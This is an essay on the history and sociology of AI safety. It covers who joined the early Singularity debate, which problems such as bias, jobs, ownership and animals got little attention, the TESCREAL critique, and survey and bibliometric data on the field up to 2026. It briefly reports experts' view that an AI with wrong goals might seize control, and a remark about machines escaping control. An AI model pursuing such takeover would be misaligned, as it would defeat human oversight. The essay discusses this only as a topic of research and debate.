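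### People who crossed over

If the arguments were good enough, they should have convinced people outside the circle that produced them, but some outsiders heard them and carried on with their own work. Sebastian Thrun took part in the first Singularity Summit and later joined the sceptical AAAI panel. Wendell Wallach, a machine ethicist, spoke at the 2007 Summit and went on writing about robots with limited jobs.

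By 2012 the groups had more contact with each other. The machine ethicist James Moor co-edited a book that included both the panel's doubts, in a reprint of Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), and the futurists' fears, in a chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm on the intelligence explosion and machine ethics.

Yudkowsky had once held the opposite view. He wrote in 2004 that at sixteen he had thought it enough to build a powerful self-improving machine and let it go, and that he did not admit its goals were a problem until he was twenty. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traces the moment when his "folly broke" to understanding, in full generality, what an optimisation process was. This is his own account, written years later, and he warns that he is unsure of the order of events. But he had no formal training before or after the change, so his education can't explain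 it.

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, is the most important case because he had so much professional standing to lose. He had not come to the subject through transhumanist mailing lists or LessWrong, but by 2014 he was writing about value alignment. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", which he co-wrote, cited Omohundro and MIRI. The argument could evidently persuade someone without a transhumanist background.

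But Russell already had the technical background the argument needed. The textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig presents AI as the design of rational agents and uses expected utility as one of its main tools. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng, who later sat on the AAAI panel, published methods for inverse reinforcement learning. Russell could fit the new worry into mathematics he had used for years. His case is therefore good evidence that people could take up the worry without belonging to the futurists' social world, but it does little to show that they could do so without sharing the futurists' way of thinking.

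Norvig, who wrote the same textbook with Russell, spoke at the 2007 Summit as a sceptic. The two men had much the same technical knowledge but responded differently, though Russell's remarks came seven years later, after the arrival of deep learning. Agreement seems to have depended less on knowing the mathematics than on believing that machines powerful enough to make it matter might arrive fairly soon.

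The short-term half of the research priorities contains questions about liability and jobs, which people outside law and economics had already raised. The AAAI panel discussed both subjects in 2009, and it had no lawyers or economists among its members. The lawyers and economists who came to Puerto Rico did have a different way of thinking, and they may have made the questions better and harder to ignore.

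### How much does a group's makeup change its topics elsewhere?

Research on other sciences gives some idea of how much people's backgrounds can affect which problems they work on. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who Do We Invent For?*, used software to analyse the text of US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely to focus on women's health than patents from all-male teams, and the difference held across decades and areas of research.

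In *Topic Choice Contributes to the Lower Rate of NIH Awards to African-American/Black Scientists*, Hoppe and colleagues (2019) found that Black applicants to the US National Institutes of Health more often proposed research on communities and populations, which won funding less often than research on basic mechanisms. Topic choice accounted for more than 20% of the gap in award rates after allowing for other factors, such as applicants' earlier achievements. A field can therefore lose topics because few people in it would propose them, and lose more when reviewers prefer other topics.

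Both studies compare people who chose their own subjects, so neither can separate selection from influence. The studies also cover topics fairly directly connected to the researchers' own lives. Being a woman has no equally direct connection to wanting to study, say, who should be allowed to choose a machine's goals.

To estimate what an effect of that size would have done at the Singularity Summits, suppose that men gave 10% of their talks on some neglected topic and that women, being 35% more likely to choose it, gave 13.5%. If women had given 28% of the talks, matching their share of the AAAI panel, instead of 7%, the topic's share would have risen from about 10.2% to 11.0%, or about one extra talk out of 127.

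The futurists, the machine ethicists and the panel differed far more than this. Having more women at the Summits would have been fairer and might have changed how people argued, but such an effect would not have turned a conference about the Singularity into one about liability or privacy. Training in a different field may influence the choice of topic more than gender does, since a discipline teaches people what counts as a problem as well as how to solve it, but neither study measured this.

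## Which problems got little attention, and who raised them?

Participants in the early debate raised most of the problems that later critics accused it of ignoring. James Hughes, a sociologist, and Marshall Brain, a computer scientist, raised several of them at the Singularity Summits. But few people in the early venues kept working on these problems, for reasons that differ by problem.

| Problem | Who raised it in the early venues | What happened to it there |
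|---|---|---|
| Whose values count when people disagree | Yudkowsky, Hibbard | Postponed |
| Unfair treatment of groups | Almost nobody | Ignored |
| Work and income | Hughes, Brain, Vinge, the AAAI panel | Rejected by some futurists, with reasons; on the agenda by 2015 |
| Power of firms and states | Hughes, Hibbard | Mentioned and mostly dropped |
| Values of people outside rich English-speaking countries | Yudkowsky, in principle | Mentioned and dropped |
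| Interests of animals | Hughes, some transhumanists | Mentioned and dropped |

### When people disagree

The question of whose values should count got little attention. Yudkowsky tried to answer it with coherent extrapolated volition, and Hibbard wanted the public to decide. But Yudkowsky thought the question could wait until somebody knew how to give a machine any lasting goal, and the workshops of 2012 to 2014 did not cover it.

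Economists and political theorists had long worked on a closely related problem. Suppose three people rank liberty, equality and security as goals for a machine. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers equality, then security, then liberty, and the third prefers security, then liberty, then equality. By two votes to one, the group prefers liberty to equality, equality to security, and security to liberty. Each person is consistent, but no utility function can represent the majority's preferences because they are circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller, who paid to go round three cities and end up back at the start.

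The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Yudkowsky's proposal also considered how strongly people wished for things, which can break the circle. But someone has to decide how to compare the strength of one person's wish with another's, and people may disagree about that too.

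Feminist critics objected to how AI researchers wrote about people in general. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's argument that logicians write of a subject S who knows a proposition p as though S could be anybody, and that a feminist critic will ask who S is. Russell and colleagues wrote in 2015 of aligning powerful systems with "our own values and preferences", which raises the same question about who "our" refers to. They were more specific about existing technology, asking, for example, how lawyers, ethicists and policymakers should involve the public in deciding when a self-driving car may accept a small risk of injuring someone to avoid expensive damage.

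### Unfair treatment of groups

This problem got the least attention at the early venues. No Summit talk was about it, judging by the titles, and neither was any paper at the machine ethics symposium. The AAAI panel does not seem to have discussed it either, though the panel had a far larger share of women than the Summits.

Evidence of the problem already existed. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's Hospital Medical School in London had discriminated against women and applicants with non-European names. The school had screened applications with a computer program designed to reproduce its human selectors' decisions. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a general analysis of bias in computer systems. Wang also cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who described how automated social services could create a "digital poorhouse".

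Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, two Black women in computer science, did the best-known later work. In 2018 they tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini had become interested in the subject when face-detection software failed to find her own face.

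If the makeup of the early venues explains any of the gaps, it probably explains this one. The research on patents and medical grants suggests that people's backgrounds matter most for topics close to their own lives, and a white man was much less likely to have an experience like Buolamwini's. Still, the early futurists were writing about imaginary machines, and many of them would have seen an admissions program that discriminated against applicants as a different subject.

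Russell and colleagues warned in 2015 that the gap between rich and poor might widen "along lines of race, class, and gender". But they were writing about automation's effect on incomes and did not discuss programs that treat groups differently.

### Work and income

The fear that machines will take people's jobs is about two centuries old. *The rise of the robots* (Skidelsky, 2013) traces it to the Luddites and to the economists David Ricardo and Karl Marx. At the 2007 Summit, Hughes said that once machines had taken over physical and intellectual labour, people might have little left to do except sex work, psychiatry and writing poetry. *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007) proposed paying everyone a "general social wage" out of what the robots produced.

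Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, devoted a talk to the subject the following year. He argued that free markets would concentrate the wealth from automation at the top, and he wanted governments to prepare for this. One critic objected to his proposals for a shorter working week and longer unemployment benefits.

The talk made part of the audience angry. IEET's *The Implications Of An Increasingly Automated Economy* describes "outrage" among people who could happily imagine robots wiping out humanity but not robots causing unemployment. That account comes from an ally, since Brain was a fellow of the institute. But Hughes (2008), in *Libertopian Doublethink on the Singularity*, quotes several of Brain's critics by name, and they gave reasons for their objections. Jason Pratt thought economic growth would have ended child labour without any law against it, and wanted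 governments to leave the labour market alone this time too. Kevin Dick complained that Brain and Vinge had both made the mistake, at the same Summit, of predicting fewer jobs for humans, which he said economic history contradicted.

Patri Friedman thought Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage refuted Brain. Suppose that in an hour a robot can write 100 pages of accounts or cook 50 meals, while a person can write one page or cook two meals. The robot is better at both, but in the time each takes to cook a meal, the robot could write two pages and the person only half a page. Both can therefore gain if the person cooks and the robot does the accounts.

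This shows that the person still has something useful to do, but not that they can live on the pay. If an hour of robot time costs $5, a robot can cook a meal for ten cents, so a person who cooks two meals an hour can't charge more than 20 cents for the hour's work. Friedman's principle and Brain's fear can both be right. Hughes added that it was odd to call the future after the Singularity unpredictable and still be sure that the market would find everyone a job.

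Hughes also proposed a test. If automation was reducing the demand for workers, the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis would create unusually few jobs. American employment did recover slowly, but Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* that AI was not to blame. He imagined an economy in which a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units make 10 of each. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, the same workers can make 15 of each. Economies had adjusted in this way for centuries, and no sudden advance in automation had occurred in 2008. Germany had twice as many robots per person as the United States, yet its unemployment rate fell from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012.

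American unemployment fell to 3.5% in 2019, which suggests that Yudkowsky was right about that decade. The journalist Kevin Drum was more concerned with the long run. In *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution* (Mother Jones, 2013), he argued that earlier machines had replaced manual work, but that machines that could do anything a human can would only create more work for robots.

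Yudkowsky agreed that if machines slowly overtook one level of human ability after another, people's labour might become worth less than their keep, as had happened to horses. But he thought this fairly unlikely, because he expected a self-improving AI to quickly surpass human intelligence before businesses had widely adopted less capable machines. After that, he thought, people would either be living happily or be dead, and they would not be looking for jobs as janitors in either case. He compared worrying about the labour market to asking how the Moon crashing into the Earth would affect trade between the United States and China.

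Yudkowsky's stated reason for rejecting unemployment as a problem of advanced AI depends almost entirely on speed. He thought AI would advance in a leap and skip the stage at which machines can do a good deal of office work, but such machines have since arrived without that leap.

By 2015 the economic effects of AI were no longer neglected. Russell and colleagues put economics first among their short-term priorities and asked about taxes, the minimum wage, retraining and a basic income. Because unemployment often brings unhappiness and isolation, they also wanted to know what allows groups who don't need to work, such as aristocrats in antiquity and many citizens of Qatar, to flourish. They cited a 1984 article on the subject in AI Magazine by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson.

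Politics seems to have divided the people who raised the problem more sharply than training did. Vinge, Moravec, Nilsson and Brain all came from computing, and some of Brain's opponents relied on economics.

### Who would own the machines?

Hughes accepted much of the futurists' forecast, which makes him a useful case for judging whether backgrounds mattered. In 2007 he agreed with the Singularity Institute that machines with general intelligence were likely and dangerous. But he said sociologists already see greater-than-human intelligence in organisations, which have memories and intentions. He thought Friendly AI was a good project that would mainly teach us how to make humans friendly, and that people with vast power needed to be accountable too.

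He suggested that people might need a licence to use software that could do as much damage as a car, just as they need one to drive, and that perhaps only governments should own the most powerful machines, as with nuclear weapons. He pointed to an agreement among 40 countries that restricted trade in supercomputers and some software, and to the Human Genome Project, which had set aside 5% of its funding for ethical, legal and social questions. He also wanted security researchers to look for dangerous software that no one had deliberately designed. As a warning, he described the Storm Worm, a program that had infected up to two million computers and attacked the researchers who tried to examine it.

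Hughes said that control of a machine only the government could own should be democratic, but he didn't explain how else to stop the government from abusing it. He did see a problem in relying on "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab". He began the talk by saying that his background was in bioethics, politics and public policy, and that he had just heard that some of the audience hated that kind of thing.

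Yudkowsky rejected the question of ownership in an imaginary interview he wrote in 2013. Someone asks what will happen to people who have no share in the corporations that own superintelligent machines. He replies that such a machine would need no money. It would invent its own manufacturing technology and rearrange matter as it liked, rather than sit in the basement of Goldman Sachs trading stocks for its masters.

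That may be a fair description of a machine that has escaped control, but ownership matters more when a machine reliably does what its owner wants, and solving the technical problem could produce such a machine. Yudkowsky had tried to deal with this in 2004 by proposing a machine that would serve everyone's wishes. He described what a well-meaning programmer should build, but gave companies and governments no reason to build it.

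### People elsewhere, and animals

Coherent extrapolated volition would have counted a farmer in Bangladesh equally with a programmer in California, but the machine would have predicted the farmer's wishes, and nobody planned to ask the farmer beforehand. Most of LessWrong's members lived in rich English-speaking countries, so they could not supply the missing views. *Democratic Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2006) lists developing countries among the groups that transhumanists should try to win over, because new technologies might help them "leapfrog" to prosperity. Hughes did not ask how these countries' values might change what transhumanists wanted.

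Some critics go further and accuse the movement of valuing people in poor countries less. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead as ranking lives saved in rich countries well above lives saved in poor ones, on the grounds that rich countries innovate more and have more productive workers. The quotation joins separate sentences from his 2013 doctoral thesis, where he put the conclusion more tentatively and added "other things being equal". The conclusion is still uncomfortable, and it follows from judging a life partly by its effects on the distant future.

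Animals got slightly more attention in the surveys than in the research. Most members of the World Transhumanist Association said their ethics covered all sentient beings, and Hughes wanted an alliance with animal rights activists. At the 2010 Summit, the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, known for her work with parrots, spoke about nonhuman intelligence. But under Yudkowsky's proposal, animals would count only as much as well-informed humans wished them to. He wrote in 2013 of making an AI "nice to humans, or nice to sentient beings in general", but did not discuss the difference, which matters greatly for animals. Russell and colleagues do not mention animals.

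Philosophers had taken animals seriously for much longer. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* came out in 1975, and LessWrong had many consequentialists, whose theory gives them no obvious reason to count only humans. A shortage of people with the right moral views therefore doesn't easily explain the lack of attention to animals.

### Gebru and Torres's explanation

The harshest account of these priorities comes from Gebru, who had by then founded the AI ethics institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Their 2024 paper is about seven connected ideologies, abbreviated as "TESCREAL": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a close relative of extropianism), rationalism (the movement around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism.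 According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the site.

Gebru and Torres asked why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do more or less any intellectual task. They trace much of the motive to what DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* calls the "Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that their argument draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

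Part of Gebru and Torres's evidence is historical. Early eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton, wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. From the 1990s, genetic technology made it possible to imagine improving people within a single generation, which Gebru and Torres see as a second wave of the same movement. Transhumanism links the two waves. Globaia dates the word to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist, popularised it.

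Gebru and Torres also point to people who belong to several of the seven groups, and to the groups' shared hopes of paradise and fears of apocalypse. They list rich supporters, including Thiel and Tallinn, and estimate that such people have put tens of billions of dollars into the movement. They find a preoccupation with IQ, support for *The Bell Curve* co-author Charles Murray, and racist statements by leading figures. In one well-known example, Bostrom wrote on the Extropians list in 1996 that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He published the message himself in January 2023, with an apology repudiating it.

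Part of Gebru and Torres's argument does not depend on history. They argue that an engineer can test a machine built for a particular job by listing what it should and should not do, but that nobody can write such a list for a machine meant to do everything. They conclude that AGI is unsafe by design. They also argue that companies use talk of extinction to present themselves as guardians of humanity while harming workers and users now.

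### What the replies establish

The claim that the groups overlapped is sound, since several regulars of the Extropians list later spoke at the Summits and attended the Puerto Rico conference. But James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh object to the conclusions Gebru and Torres draw from these connections. In an essay they discussed on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), they treat the critique as a conspiracy theory and argue that the left needs its own futurism. Hughes had complained about white, affluent libertarians in 2002, so he was hardly defending the movement out of habit. Still, "conspiracy theory" is too strong a term for the claim that people who knew and funded one another also influenced one another.

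A better objection to the TESCREAL label is that it implies guilt by association. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, thinks the label helps outsiders see the assumptions behind conversations in Silicon Valley, just as "liberal democracy" would help a medieval peasant see what Republicans and Democrats share. But it misleads when critics assume that everyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Individual quotations can mislead in a similar way. People of Color in Tech reports that Bostrom is "particularly concerned" about less intelligent people having more children. He included this possibility in a 2002 list of existential risks, but added that evolution was too slow for it to matter before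 other developments overtook it.

*Against TESCREALISM* points out that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. If having a eugenicist ancestor made an idea eugenicist, the paper argues, then anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. The historical argument is therefore no reason to reject the forecast about AI. This reasoning doesn't answer the charge of present racism, which is about what people say now, or the argument about testing.

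The argument about testing has a different weakness. A personal computer also has no fixed purpose, and governments regulate particular uses of it, such as fraud. Developers can likewise test a general machine for particular dangers, though they will miss the ones nobody thought of.

The historical account leaves out an older motive. By the mid-1950s, AI researchers were already trying to reproduce human intelligence in general, and Wiener and Good were worried or excited about the possible results long before the Extropy Institute existed. Transhumanists may have helped revive this aim and certainly helped fund it, but they did not need eugenics to get the idea.

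### Extinction first

The early writers' own reason for their priorities was simpler: human extinction would be worse than any other harm, and hardly anyone was trying to prevent AI from causing it. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and research lowered that chance to 0.99%, the research would save 800,000 lives on average. Because so few people were doing this research, one more could plausibly make a difference.

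The figures become much larger if future people count. In 2013 Bostrom used an estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 100 million lives. Torres objects that such calculations could justify almost anything done to people alive now.

Brennan replies that most people already care about future generations, or they would not make sacrifices to limit climate change. Brennan also argues that people who work on AI risk mostly think the danger is large and close, so their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or trillions of unborn people. On this view, "the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about factual matters", and whether people worry most about AI depends on whether they expect it to kill everyone within 30 years.

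This is mostly right about the early debate, because Yudkowsky and the AAAI panel disagreed far more about what would happen than about whether extinction would be bad. But concern for future people does matter when deciding how fast to build advanced AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* points out that building it quickly might kill everyone, while delaying it might mean that a nuclear war ends civilisation first and the large future population never exists. Anyone who gives great weight to that population may accept a risk that the present public would refuse, so people who put extinction first still have to decide whose values count.

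The point about neglect is also weaker than it looks. In 2007 very few people were working on licences for powerful AI or on dividing the wealth it produced, so those problems were neglected too. The early writers had to choose between problems by their scale, which they estimated by assuming an intelligence explosion. Concentrating on one technical problem was reasonable for a tiny institute that believed in the explosion, but that belief was a poor reason for a whole field to do the same once it had more people and money.

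### Machines that learned from human writing

The early debate and most of its critics also failed to anticipate how today's large language models would be developed. Writers about machine goals usually imagined an agent whose designers had chosen its goal and written it down. Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate was largely about whether such machines could rapidly improve themselves. A large language model instead learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing, and its developers then adjust its behaviour with more training, without giving it an explicit utility function to maximise.

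Early writers expected artificial minds to be very strange. Yudkowsky described all human minds as one tiny dot in a vast space of possible minds. Hughes told the 2007 Summit that he had fed a gecko for ten years without ever feeling that they had communicated, and he expected an artificial mind to be as hard to reach. Language models, however, can discuss a user's divorce in fluent English. The old problem of explaining to a machine what people mean now looks quite different, though this fluency doesn't prove that a model cares about the user, since a machine can describe human values without pursuing them.

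When machines learn from what people write, the neglected problems become central to the subject. Such a machine will learn from some people more than others and pick up their prejudices, so bias is part of the question of what values it has. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan showed that a program trained on web pages associated European American names more strongly with pleasant words than it did African American names.

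Adding linguists or sociologists to the Summits would probably not have helped anyone predict that word prediction could produce a machine that also writes programs and argues about ethics. In 1951, Claude Shannon measured how well people could guess the next letter of an English text, and engineers later used word prediction in speech recognition and translation. But these specialists did not generally expect it to lead to such a machine. The leading AI researchers on the 2009 panel did not foresee it either.

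Early writers on machine values might have paid more attention to a few hints about machines that learn from people. Hughes suggested in 2007 that intelligence might come from something like Google, which combined what billions of people had written and fed it back to them, rather than from a mind designed in isolation. In 2015 Russell and colleagues asked how well a machine's learned version of a human concept would hold up in radically new situations, and noted that there had been little work on this. Rzepka and Araki came closest in 2005, when they proposed a machine that would learn right and wrong from the web. They presented the proposal to the machine ethicists, but the Friendly AI writers seem to have taken no notice.

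## How much of the founding mix and agenda remains in 2026?

The question of what values machines should have is now part of the field of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and policy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. For 2022, McAleese had estimated 300 and 100.

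McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, and used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. One reader, who worked at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people, thought only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. Another expected the total to be too low, because many academics study AI safety without belonging to an organisation known for it, and suggested looking for missing organisations in China. Apart Research, a non-profit, appears on the list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese's total of 1,100 is therefore a rough count of staff at organisations known for AI safety, and the number of people working on the subject is probably higher.

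Even on this count, the 77 people in the Puerto Rico booklet would make up only 7% of the field. If the field still resembles the early venues, that must be mostly because of who has joined since.

### Men, women and programmers

Women are still scarce on LessWrong and among alignment researchers, but much less so among people trying to enter the field.

| Group | Period | People | Share of women |
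|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong respondents | 2012 | 1,195 | 10.1% |
| LessWrong respondents | 2024 | 279 | 11.5% |
| Alignment researchers | early 2024 | about 125 | about 10% |
| Effective altruists who gave their gender | 2024 | 1,916 | 26.3% |
| Applicants to MATS | two cohorts before summer 2026 | 1,545 | 28.0% |
| Successful applicants to MATS | same cohorts | 124 | 26.6% |

For comparison, *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) puts women at 22% of the AI and machine learning workforce. The alignment researchers answered a survey advertised on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so they may be closer to those communities than the average researcher. Effective altruists are a broader group, and many care more about global health or animals than about AI.

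MATS is a research programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS (2026). MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 7.6% of female applicants and 8.0% of male applicants succeeded in the two cohorts before that, which gives no sign that selection favoured men. In winter 2023–24, MATS had about four men for every woman among its fellows, but twelve among its mentors. Mentors have a large say in what fellows study, so it may take years for a more mixed intake to affect who sets the topics.

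LessWrong users' occupations have changed more than their gender mix or moral views. The shares below include people who skipped the question.

| LessWrong respondents | 2012 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 27.8 | 32.0 |
| White, not Hispanic | 84.6% | 75.6% |
| Living in the United States | 54.9% | 48.4% |
| Practical computing | 29.0% | 35.1% |
| AI | 3.3% | 14.7% |
| Philosophy | 3.0% | 1.4% |
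| Libertarians | 30.3% | 25.4% |
| Consequentialists | 62.0% | 59.1% |

Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story was still the most common way people found the forum, nearly ten years after he finished it. But survey turnout has fallen sharply. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reports 558 responses, and the 2024 survey drew half as many. About half of the 2024 respondents had answered an earlier survey, so some of the stability may come from the same people giving the same answers. They can't all have been respondents in 2012, though, because the average age rose by only four years over those twelve years.

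The effective altruists were also 75% white, and many had studied at leading universities in Britain and the United States. Only four people in the 2024 LessWrong survey, or 1.4%, described themselves as Black. The large technology companies are a low standard for comparison. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* reports that fewer than 5% of employees at Microsoft, Google and Facebook were Black between 2018 and 2020.

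### What they study

The mathematical research on ideal agents that MIRI's workshops promoted, which people now call agent foundations, has nearly vanished. The technical organisations on McAleese's list that were active in 2025 had about 620 people, only eight of them at organisations devoted to agent foundations. MIRI appears on the list twice, as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy group with five people.

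Conference papers show a similar change. A language model sorted the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the three main machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. It classed 2,328 as AI safety, and only 27 of these were about agent foundations. The largest group, with 657 papers, was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Methods of training models to behave as intended came second with 457. Just 26 were about policy, but policy researchers mostly publish elsewhere.

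Safety papers grew from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and most of the growth came from outside the institutions that the early debate produced. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 with available text in 2026. The count misses some links and leaves out the forum posts and reports in which the older organisations publish much of their work. Still, many people now study AI safety without any visible tie to the community around LessWrong.

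The share of women on LessWrong and the moral views of its members hardly changed between 2012 and 2024, while the research changed almost completely. This is further evidence that a group's makeup doesn't determine what it studies. The machines changed, and researchers can now run experiments on them.

The original fear has lasted better than the original methods. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Asked how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, the experts most often answered that an AI system with the wrong goals would take control. Seven accepted this account to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer sought a wide range of opinion, but nobody from MIRI was available, and MIRI's staff would presumably have added to the seven.

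The MATS applications are rare evidence of how background relates to choice of topic. Among 719 applicants for the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes, men leaned more towards interpretability, and women towards governance and research on how AI systems can cooperate. MATS staff suggested that this was because there are more men in software, physics and mathematics and more women in the humanities. If they are right, gender affects topics mainly through what people have studied. Because the applicants chose their own interests, this is evidence of selection rather than influence.

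### Two groups of authors

The early venues neglected unfair treatment of groups more than any other problem. The research literature on it is now about as large as the one on AI safety, and the two have mostly different authors.

Roytburg and Miller (2026) measured the separation between AI safety and ethics research in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They presented the study at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists partly to bring the two sides together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and listed 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then checked every paper that matched a keyword, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

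Each paper's score was the share of its matched keywords that came from the safety list rather than the ethics list. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. By this measure, 2,874 papers were pure safety (a score of 1), 2,959 were pure ethics (a score of 0) and 609, or 9.5%, were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out those with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people on the same side. The figure was 73.5% for links involving a safety author and 68.2% for links involving an ethics author. The overall figure is higher than both because links across the divide are included in each side's figure but counted only once in the total. Out of 1,000 links, their results imply about 469 between safety authors, 362 between ethics authors and 169 across the divide.

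If these authors had chosen their partners without regard to side, about 51% of the links would still have joined people on the same side. The separation is much too large to be due to chance.

Roytburg and Miller deal less well with authors who work on both subjects. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which cannot be true of these authors, and they do not explain how they assigned them to a side. But a single stray keyword was enough to classify an author as mixed, so the share who work seriously on both is surely lower than 51%.

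Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact between the safety and ethics fields depends on a small elite and could easily break down. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety author and an ethics author. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%.

Their own comparison weakens this conclusion. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random across the same network, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing papers with a great many others, and has little to do with safety or ethics. A better sign of distance is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

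Co-authorship is also a narrow measure of contact, because people can read and use the work of researchers they never write with. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this. They recommend shared tests that require a model both to resist misuse and to treat groups fairly, and conference tracks where technical researchers and social scientists are expected to write together.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

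In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed had trained at Berkeley's School of Information, studied China's social credit system and worked at the AI Now Institute, which belongs to the ethics side.

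Their method was descriptive. They traced where the group's main ideas came from, then analysed four channels through which, Princeton CITP explains in its summary, the community builds itself and produces knowledge:

- **Forums and career advice.** The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, debates on forums and takes a job building language models in order to reduce the risks.
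- **Forecasting.** Predictions of when very capable AI will arrive affect which work seems urgent. A researcher who expects it in two years has little reason to begin a six-year doctorate.
- **Research papers.** Members post many of them on their own forums, where other members are the first to read and judge them.
- **Prize competitions.** The sponsor chooses the question, and even the losers spend weeks thinking about it in the sponsor's terms.

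Ahmed and colleagues also stressed the role of money, especially the grants that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried funded in 2022 before his exchange went bankrupt. They thought the community's ideas had spread well beyond it because its members now worked in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Wang draws on their account to describe the culture behind much of today's AI research and policymaking.

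The four channels are easy to recognise in the early debate. SL4 and LessWrong were forums, the Singularity Summits were full of forecasts, and MIRI published its own technical reports. But any new field needs ways to recruit people and share results, so the existence of these channels is no evidence that the ideas they carry are wrong. Ahmed and colleagues' case would be stronger if they showed that the channels had kept out good objections.

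The people the paper described said little in reply, at least on LessWrong. When a member posted the abstract and introduction there, none of the three comments disputed the argument. One reader complained of large blocks of text and could not find the main point, another comment suggested a change to the formatting, and the third explained that the person posting had not written the paper.

Insiders have made similar criticisms. When the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* listed the movement's mistakes, common answers included being too insular, relying too much on theoretical argument and ignoring policy. They also disagreed with one another more than the interviewer had expected, which counts against treating them as a community with a single outlook.

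Effective altruists may even overestimate how much they agree. In early 2024, about 250 of them who did not work on technical alignment rated how promising work on AI and other existential risks was. Their average rating was 3.84 out of 5, but they predicted that other effective altruists would give it 4.43. A newcomer who wanted to fit in would therefore have been adjusting to more support than there was.

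### The price of working fast

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, makes a related case from closer to the field. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also one of the main funders of AI safety. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. The essay describes researchers who live, work and socialise together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, train newcomers in programmes that the same few donors support, and publish online instead of waiting for journals.

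Much of this has practical reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when new models appear so often. The independent researcher Alex Altair found it much easier to recruit people he already knew, because he had to vet strangers. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

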